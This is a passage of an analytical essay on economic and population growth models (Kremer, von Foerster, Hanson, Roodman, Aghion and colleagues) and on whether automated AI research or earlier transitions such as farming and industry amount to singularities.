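Here α (unrelated to Kremer's α) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include someone who copies unusually well, and the next generation learns from that person.

If β is 1, a skill with an α of 7 stays at the same level in a population of about 620. A harder skill, with an α of 9, needs about 4,550 people to stay level. A population of 4,000 would therefore improve the easy skill while slowly losing the hard one. Kremer used estimates of 1,200 to 5,000 for Tasmania's population, but nobody knows the right values of α and β for making bone tools.

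Population matters less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Doubling the number of learners adds the same amount to Δz whether the population was a thousand or a billion. If z measures technology on a logarithmic scale and better technology feeds more people, the percentage growth rate of population rises only with the logarithm of population. This produces double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's equations, so population does not become infinite at a finite date.

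Critics doubt that population size explains much about real toolkits. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers make more complex tools where food is riskier to obtain, regardless of population size. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in small societies learn largely from their parents and other relatives, not from the best practitioner. Tasmanians may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer had much use for them.

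Some evidence supports Henrich. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that the more populous ones had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex tools. The sample is small, but island societies have fairly clear boundaries, whereas it is often unclear which hunter-gatherers count as one population. Very small, isolated groups probably have trouble keeping difficult skills, but this doesn't show that the next billion people will speed up technology as much as the last billion did.

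### Doomsday on a Friday

In the 1960 *Science* paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed that human populations grow faster as they get larger, because people can communicate and so form larger coalitions against nature. By contrast, biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle.

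They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. It gave the population N in year t as

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of about five and a half years. Since people had always managed to feed themselves, the paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Kremer presumed that the date was a joke, but his own coefficient gives nearly the same date. With annual growth of 0.524 percentage points per billion people, the population of 1950 would become infinite around the end of 2025.

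| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | about 8 billion |

Von Foerster's population forecast was too low for three decades. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that it did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population fell below it from around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still put the real population above the forecast in 1994, but the two curves were so close by then that small differences in the estimates determine which was higher.

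For the day before doomsday, the formula gave a population of about 60 trillion. The actual number was around 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster had described the pattern of growth correctly just as it stopped holding. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, a few years after the paper came out.

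### How the loop broke

In the feedback loop, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to support a larger population. The second step failed because people who could afford more children began to have fewer.

The simple model rules this out by assuming that population adjusts immediately to technology. Kremer also analysed a version in which population takes time to grow. At first, technology improves so slowly that births keep up with it, and income hardly changes. But population growth has a maximum rate, and technology eventually improves too fast for population to keep up, so income per person rises. At high incomes, people have better-paid uses for their time and invest more in educating each child, so family size falls, which ends the acceleration.

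The demographer Dean Spears says in Popular Science that the population boom came from better nutrition, sanitation and medicine, which kept children alive, and not from larger families. Child mortality can fall only once from its old level to nearly zero, so the boom could not have kept accelerating. This is a good objection to von Foerster's extrapolation, but a weaker one to Kremer's account of the past, because sanitation and medicine are themselves accumulated knowledge.

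Birth rates have kept falling, from 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to MIT. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news report, puts the average number of children per woman at about 2.2, down from four in the mid-1970s, and cites a United Nations forecast that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the birth rate is probably already too low for humanity to replace itself, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The population can still grow for decades after the birth rate falls below replacement level, because the large generations born earlier are having their children.

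A shrinking population could reverse the loop. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) finds that in standard models, living standards then stagnate as the population shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose that ideas raise productivity by 1 percent this year, and that the number of people looking for ideas falls by 1 percent a year. If productivity growth is proportional to that number, each year's growth rate is 1 percent smaller than the last. All future growth combined would make people only about 2.7 times as productive as they are now.

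### The cost of the next idea

Rich countries have so far made up for slower population growth by sending a larger share of people into research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth did not rise with it. Growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

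They estimate that each time the productivity of the whole economy doubles, a further percentage point of growth takes almost nine times as much research. Thorstad's figures for computer chips, which come from their paper, show that the research needed rises much less with each doubling.

One possible reason is that people have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper on American inventors. He found that each decade, the inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the size of their teams grew by about 17 percent. They also became less likely to move between fields. As knowledge accumulates, people either spend longer learning or learn a smaller part of it and need more colleagues to cover the rest.

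The other common explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first, as in Thorstad's comparison with fishing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that an AI able to absorb far more existing knowledge than people can might escape the burden of knowledge, but the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

### Can a fixed number of researchers cause a divergence?

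Suppose that the number of researchers, S, never changes, and that technology grows according to

dA/dt = gSA^φ

As in Sandberg's equation for knowledge, φ measures how much past ideas help people find new ones, and only a φ above 1 leads to infinity at a definite date. If the starting growth rate is r, that date comes after 1/((φ − 1)r) years. Here is what happens when technology starts out growing by 2 percent a year:

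| φ | Size of technology after 100 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1% |
| 0 | 3 times | 0.67% |
| −2.1 | 1.9 times | 0.28% |

The last row corresponds to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy. With their estimate for chips, φ would be about 0.8, much closer to 1 but still below it.

Kremer also concluded that φ is at most 1. If it were higher, growth would speed up at an increasing pace. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so it would have risen by more than 1.5 percentage points during the twentieth, but it didn't.

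How could population have grown hyperbolically if ideas have diminishing returns? One of Kremer's estimates reconciles the two. It sets φ at 0.4 and assumes that research output grows slightly faster than population, as population to the power 1.2. With a fixed population, growth would slow down. But if each advance also increases the number of people, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population to the power

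1.2 − ⅓(1 − 0.4) = 1

This is exactly the hyperbolic case. The growing number of inventors more than made up for the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Accumulation alone therefore gives little reason to expect a break. Growth diverges only if ideas increase something that produces more ideas. Population played this role until people began to have fewer children, and machines could take it over. Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that slower population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI might revive it, because money could then buy researchers directly.

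### Machines in place of children

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a specific date. They class Kurzweil's forecast as Type I and Vinge's as Type II.

Type I can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods while people still do the research. Output is then AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. If society invests a share s of its output in new machines, the stock grows at a rate of sA per year, ignoring wear. With s = 0.2 and A = 0.1, that is 2 percent. Doubling A doubles this rate, so if technology improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of output keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

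Type II can happen if machines do all the research:

dA/dt = KA^φ

The machines take the place of the researchers, S, in the earlier equation, and their number grows. New ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. A divergence then requires only φ > 0, instead of φ > 1. At Kremer's value of 0.4, growth would slow down with a fixed number of human researchers but diverge with automated research. At Bloom and colleagues' value of −2.1, growth would not diverge even with automated research.

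If machines do all the work in both production and research, the requirement disappears. Combining the two equations shows that the number of machines eventually grows in proportion to A^(2−φ). Substituting this for K makes technology's increase per unit of time proportional to A² for any φ below 1. In this extreme case, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas delays the divergence but can't prevent it.

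Aghion and colleagues also show that automation doesn't have to be complete if tasks can substitute for each other fairly easily. Suppose that machines do the same share of tasks in production and in research, and that output is proportional to technology. Their condition then works out at a share above 38 percent if φ is 0.4, and above 76 percent if φ is −2.1. (Philip Trammell found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one.)

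The assumption about substitution matters most. If the economy needs every task and can't do much less of one by doing more of another, the tasks that people still do will limit growth. Even complete automation might not help if some essential process is hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, which had become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency had improved only modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. They add that economic growth did not accelerate during that time. Physical limits would also end any Type II explosion before output became infinite. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, therefore ask whether growth could resemble such an explosion for a while, until the economy ran short of something like land or energy.

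### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of such an explosion in economic statistics. His analysis also depends on how easily information can substitute for labour, energy and materials. If it can do so easily enough, rapid progress in computing will speed up the whole economy. Otherwise that progress will eventually make almost no difference, because people will still need things like food that computers can't produce.

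Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that when one input becomes cheaper, people use so much more of it that its share of total spending rises. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. The ratio of capital's income to labour's then rises by about 2 percent a year, even without extra investment. If capital starts with a third of all income, it gets half after 35 years and two thirds after 70. Economic growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.8, capital's share would fall.

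Nordhaus derived six tests from this kind of model. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, before an economic singularity productivity growth should accelerate and capital's share of income should approach 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing instead. Overcoming Bias reports that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. According to the summary, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

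These tests are good at detecting a break that has already reached the economy, but poor at predicting one. Nordhaus applied them to data from before the current AI systems, when machines did very little research by themselves. National statistics would also be slow to show a feedback loop inside a few laboratories. If AI progress doubled in speed but each improvement took five years to reach factories and offices, productivity growth would look normal for years.

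In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors. An advance in one sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

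The 5 percent figure suggests that software research might need only a little help from the rest of the economy. But the six-year figure comes from extending recent trends in a simple simulation, and bottlenecks can still stop the explosion unless machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the two-type analysis, expects a slower change in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He thinks automating intelligence could well raise US growth above the roughly 2 percent a year of the past 150 years, but that weak links will slow the acceleration. For example, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

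### A million ordinary researchers

AI companies expect to automate their own research soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60 percent chance that AI research will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028 (cited in Lermen, 2026). *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a claim that "millions of automated researchers" could compress a decade of progress in algorithms. The emphasis is on the number of researchers, and none of them needs to be smarter than a person.

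Whether this would be an intelligence explosion depends on what the AIs work on. Suppose a million AIs are doing research, each exactly as able as a good human researcher. If they work on medicine and materials, and the profits pay for more of them, the result is Kremer's loop with investment in place of births. Knowledge would grow explosively, but the machines would not become more intelligent. If they instead try to design more intelligent AI and succeed, they have started Good's intelligence explosion, with a society of agents as the designer.

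The hardest case is a million researchers who find cheaper ways to run themselves. Suppose they take two years to halve the cost of running one copy, so that the same budget pays for two million. If twice as many researchers work twice as fast, each halving takes half as long as the last, and the whole series ends after four years, as the speed doublings do for the programs on ever faster computers. After ten halvings there would be about a billion researchers, none more intelligent than the original million.

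However, doubling the number of researchers usually raises output less than doubling their speed, because some work has to happen in order. If output rises only with the square root of their number, the series takes 6.8 years instead of four. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that even this overestimates progress in the long run. In standard growth models, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But at some point, additional researchers would have nothing useful to do until the current experiments finished. If that happened after ten doublings in the square-root example, each later halving of cost would take about three weeks. Growth would then be exponential, with no singular date, though the difference would matter to hardly anyone outside the laboratory.

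Estimates of how far such loops would go are mostly informed judgements. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. In both cases, progress could come from more capable models or from cheaper copies, and either might have a similar effect on the world at first.

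AI researchers would have an advantage over a million human researchers even if they were no more intelligent. Each human researcher needs some twenty years of education, and nobody can copy what one person has learned into another. A developer can train a model once and then copy it with everything it has learned. The burden of knowledge would still exist, but most of the learning would happen once per model instead of once per researcher.

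This makes it difficult to tell more knowledge from more intelligence. A physics student today can solve problems that Isaac Newton couldn't, but we don't conclude that the student is more intelligent. A late copy of an AI researcher might likewise solve problems that the first copies couldn't only because it had a better library. To check, researchers could give an early and a late model the same library and the same unfamiliar problems. If they did equally well, the progress between them came from accumulated knowledge, but if the late model did much better, the machines had also become more intelligent.

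## Has human history already had breaks of this kind?

Eden and colleagues' template for a singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth and a discontinuity, but not machines. Language, farming, writing and industry could therefore all qualify, although none of them involved a machine that designs better machines.

### Four candidates

Language is the hardest case to assess. It presumably increased the stock of ideas that people could share, since speech lets one person's discovery reach everyone within earshot, and shared ideas lead to more ideas. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) dates language to between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago. But *Three Stages in the Evolution of Culture and Cognition*, P2P Foundation's summary of the psychologist Merlin Donald's theory, dates words to tens if not hundreds of thousands of years ago. Nobody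 has figures that would show how speech affected growth. Still, no other break was as hard to foresee, because an animal without language couldn't even have asked what a world with language would be like.

*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes a study of 200 cemeteries, which suggests that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 after people began to farm. More food supported more people, who could clear more land and grow more food. If 4.5 births had been just enough to keep the population level, 10 would have multiplied it almost 3,000-fold in ten generations, so growth this fast can't have lasted. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* describes a new pattern of high fertility combined with high mortality, and *A model of long-term population growth* holds that births and deaths must have moved back towards balance within a few centuries.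 *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose sharply when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. The first farmers could have foreseen bigger harvests, but probably not cities or taxes.

Societies grew larger once they had writing. Communities without it usually had fewer than 200 members and kept order through kinship and the fear of feuds, according to William Benzon's *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017). Literate societies had kingdoms, courts and contracts. Records let them govern and tax more people, and the taxes paid for more scribes. A villager who relied on cousins for protection would have struggled to imagine a law that strangers enforce.

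Industry has by far the best figures. Both population and output per person grew, drawing on science and fossil fuels. Yakovenko (2025) found in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step from 1700 to 2000. That is weak evidence about causes, since any two things that rise for three centuries will correlate, but coal clearly mattered. As an example of what people couldn't foresee, Benzon says that nobody in the ninth century could have imagined a steam locomotive or a telephone.

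### Hanson's growth regimes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) treats history as a few growth regimes, long periods in which the economy grows exponentially at one characteristic rate until it shifts to another.

A shift between regimes doesn't require any sector to speed up. Suppose the old sector of an economy doubles every 1,000 years, and a new sector, which starts at a thousandth of its size, doubles every 15 years. The new sector overtakes the old one after about 150 years, and its share of the economy goes from 10 to 90 percent in about a century. Overall growth rises from under 0.1 percent a year to more than 4 percent, although each sector's growth rate stays the same.

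Something like this may have happened with science. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He regards this as only weak evidence that science was the new sector.

His data are estimates of world output over two million years, most of them inferred from population. A draft from May 2000 gives these results for the version he prefers:

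| Regime | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of output it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks absurd, but it follows from how Hanson combines the regimes. If x is the output of the old regime and y that of the new one, total output is

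(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the plain sum of the two. A larger a makes the transition sharper. For farming, a is 2.4, which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. For industry it is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and better factories improved farming. With that value, the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way between the two regimes, with 2020 as the midpoint.

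If a new regime sped up growth as much as an earlier one did, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These figures are less certain than their precision suggests, because they come from only three earlier transitions, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies. Hanson's simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Its date for the next regime is just as uncertain, and could be 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier regime it is compared with.

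According to the final abstract, the pattern "weakly suggests" a regime within the next century whose doubling time is measured in days. Hanson described the paper more boldly in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a March 2000 mailing list message, as basically predicting a "singularity".

### Roodman's single process

David Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted one process to the whole period since 10,000 BC. If y is world output, his model is roughly

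growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much output people invest in future growth, δ is usually a loss from wear and forgetting, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is 0, and any B above 0 can lead to infinite size in a finite time.

Kremer had already estimated an equation of this kind for population, but he treated the errors in each period as separate. In Roodman's model, a shock in one period affects later ones. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and might delay an invention by a thousand years. Under this model, actual history is one of many paths the same process could have taken.

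Roodman had 36 estimates of output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He chose the parameter values that made this history most probable. He estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. In almost all the simulations that start from 2019, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a standard error of eight years.

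Roodman thinks the result could point to much faster growth, most plausibly through AI, or to a collapse, but he doesn't expect infinite output. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in a related model, output shot up and then fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

When Roodman's model is run forward from 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But when the model predicts each figure from the one before, its errors follow a pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was at successively higher percentiles of the predictions, and the percentiles have fallen steadily since 1960. The Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown stood out even more when Roodman also estimated the model's constants using only earlier data. He accepts that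 these streaks violate the model, in which deviations above and below the predictions should come in no particular order.

The slowdown also affects the forecast date. In a model like this, the time left before divergence is about 1/(B × growth rate). A median date 28 years after 2019 therefore implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but output grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. The forecast of 2047 assumes that the world economy will quickly return to a trend it has been falling behind for decades.

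### Was there a break at all?

Hanson and Roodman agree that growth became enormously faster, but they disagree about whether the rules governing growth changed. Hanson thinks industry brought a new growth rate that the farming economy could not have reached just by getting larger as it had before. Roodman thinks a larger economy grows faster under the same rules, and that the Industrial Revolution was an unusually long run of luck on top of that.

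But Roodman's own results suggest at least one break. When he starts the model a million years ago, it gives humanity a 97.8 percent chance of never taking off. In one set of 99 simulations, only one economy took off. He suggests that we may have been lucky, since people who study economic history can only exist in a world where growth took off, or that the model's constants should not be the same before and after language. He prefers the estimates that begin in 10,000 BC partly because they avoid this problem, which amounts to treating language as a change of regime.

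Hanson's regimes can also lead to a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Suppose every regime lasts for nine doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the one before. A regime with 15-year doublings lasts 135 years, the next lasts 16 months and the one after that five days. Infinitely many regimes would fit into about 136 years. Hanson thinks it is unreasonable to expect an endless series, but Roodman is right that a series of exponential regimes can diverge in finite time, as a smooth curve can.

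To tell the two accounts apart, we'd need to know how fast the economy grew between about 5000 BC and AD 1700. If farming was a regime, the growth rate should have been roughly constant during that time. If one process was at work throughout, the rate should have risen gradually as the economy got bigger.

### How good are the old figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth in this period was hyperbolic. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

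An error in the population estimate for AD 1 could create the appearance of accelerating growth. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by an average of 0.038 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was really 50 percent larger, these rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and the acceleration disappears. HYDE, a widely used historical database, gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for AD 1.

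Roodman tested his result against errors in the data. Cutting the earliest outputs by 63 percent, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median date only from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. Because each test shifted all the early figures in the same direction, the tests show that the date is robust to a general bias. They don't show that we could distinguish smooth growth from growth in steps if the errors went in different directions.

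In a comment replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence. A model with three exponentials has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it's wrong. (Hanson's preferred version has eight constants, while Roodman's model has four.) Christiano also argued that people take separate regimes seriously mainly because of a traditional story about two revolutions, which is no more reliable than the population figures.

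The best evidence in *Hyperbolic growth* is its more recent data on how long world output took to double. Starting from AD 1, the doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, which brings the series to 1975. A single jump between two constant growth rates would not produce this pattern. Hanson can fit it only by spreading the transition over four centuries, which makes it hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. Both accounts have fit the data poorly since 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer, whereas continuous acceleration implies shorter doublings and Hanson's preferred version implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year by 2019.

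Christiano finds a jump more plausible for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they farm. If the amount they find hardly changes and the amount they farm keeps growing, overall growth speeds up once farming supplies a large share.

Newer data haven't settled the matter. Yakovenko fitted population since 10,000 BC and found that the growth curve changed around 1693, when growth became about four times as fast. Growth was already faster than exponential before then, but the earlier curve would give only 0.8 billion people today and wouldn't diverge until 3130. This would make both sides partly right, because growth was accelerating before industry and there was also a break. In *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, Stutz (2014) also argues that modern growth can't be separated from older changes in institutions and family life.

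However, Yakovenko's early figures come from HYDE. Roodman avoided an earlier edition of its population series because it seemed to add interpolated numbers to the old estimates without adding information. *Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth* (2024) puts a 4.6-fold jump in the growth rate around 4700 BC, close to Hanson's date for farming. Yakovenko sees nothing unusual at that date and describes growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC as roughly exponential.

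Better evidence would have to come from archaeology. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* explains that archaeologists now estimate population growth from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. *A model of long-term population growth* reports long stretches of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, whether or not people farmed, separated by declines and plateaus. This fits poorly with Roodman's view, which implies that the growth rate should have been rising, and with Hanson's, which implies that foragers shouldn't have grown like farmers. But Christiano distrusts the method when people change how they live, because a village leaves different remains from a camp even if the population is the same.

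The evidence for a large change in growth after about 1700 is therefore good, but it doesn't show whether the change was a new regime or the steep part of an old curve. For farming, the evidence for regional surges is better than the evidence for a permanent change in the world's growth rate.

### New ways of thinking

Benzon looks for the break somewhere else. With the linguist David Hays, he argued that human culture has developed four mechanisms for forming abstract ideas, each of which depends on a new medium:

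| Medium | Mechanism | Kind of thinking | Emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Metaphor | Abstraction | 50,000 years ago |
| Writing | Defining words with other words | Rationalization | 5,000 years ago |
| Calculation | Algorithm | Theory | 500 years ago |
| Computing | Control | Model | 50 years ago |

Benzon and Hays got the basic idea from Walter Wiora, who divided the history of music into four ages. Their theory also resembles the work of Jean Piaget, the psychologist who argued that a ten-year-old reasons differently from a five-year-old, as well as knowing more facts. In each new regime, people can examine the tools that earlier people thought with. For instance, someone who studies methods of calculation, rather than only using them, can ask which is fastest or whether any method could solve a given problem.

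This makes singularities a recurring part of history. People before each transition couldn't have imagined the world after it, because they lacked the concepts. But Benzon says the transitions have no sharp boundaries and are easiest to see in retrospect. Old ways of thinking survive alongside new ones. He classifies a culture by what an influential minority can do routinely, so much of the population may not have made the transition. A culture can also go back, as he thinks Europe did after the fall of Rome.

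The theory explains better than a growth curve does why foresight fails, but its dates are much less convincing. Each regime begins a tenth as long ago as the one before, so if the pattern continued, infinitely many new regimes would already have begun by the time of writing. Benzon notices part of this problem, that a fifth regime should have begun five years earlier, and replies that people need time to think their way out of the system they grew up in. But he also traces the newest kind of thinking back to Darwin, long before electronic computers, which doesn't fit the tenfold spacing. The spacing also fails at the early end if speech is hundreds of thousands of years old.

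Benzon (2023), in *The Evolution of Cognition*, notes that the theory does not rule out further mechanisms. In the 2017 essay he expected a fifth regime but doubted that superintelligent machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. He argued that a machine that got faster at Aristotle's physics would not discover Newton's, and that machines would have to work through the four kinds of thinking in order, as students do. The second argument now looks weak because language models learn from texts that already contain all four kinds, though this does not settle whether they can create a fifth.

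### Can a break take centuries?

None of these four changes made anything infinite or raised a growth rate overnight, so whether they were discontinuous depends on what we compare their length with. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson points out that each transition took much less time than one doubling in the regime before it. The shift to farming easily meets this standard. In his preferred model, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way to its new level, about 1 percent of a hunting doubling. The same change took 430 years for industry, almost half of a farming doubling, so industry is a much less clear case.

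The shift to industry was a sharper break than the shift to farming for the people who lived through it, even though it is the smoother of the two in Hanson's model. The transition to farming took about a hundred generations, and most people probably lived much as their parents had. But world output doubled three times between 1860 and 1960, within one long lifetime.

Eden and colleagues require a discontinuity in human history, so a break that took centuries can count even if no one experienced it as sudden. Farming qualifies if Hanson is right about the growth rates. Industry also qualifies, though more for how thoroughly it changed life than for how suddenly it began. Writing has no growth regime of its own in Hanson's model, so the case for it rests on changes in thought and government. Language may have been the largest break, but without figures we can't say whether it was quick.

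Centuries were short compared with the old doubling times, but the world economy now doubles in roughly 20 years. If another transition took the same fractions of a doubling time as the transitions to farming and industry did, it would last between eleven weeks and nine years. Two cases are a poor basis for a forecast, but a transition that fast would be a break for the people living through it as well as for historians.
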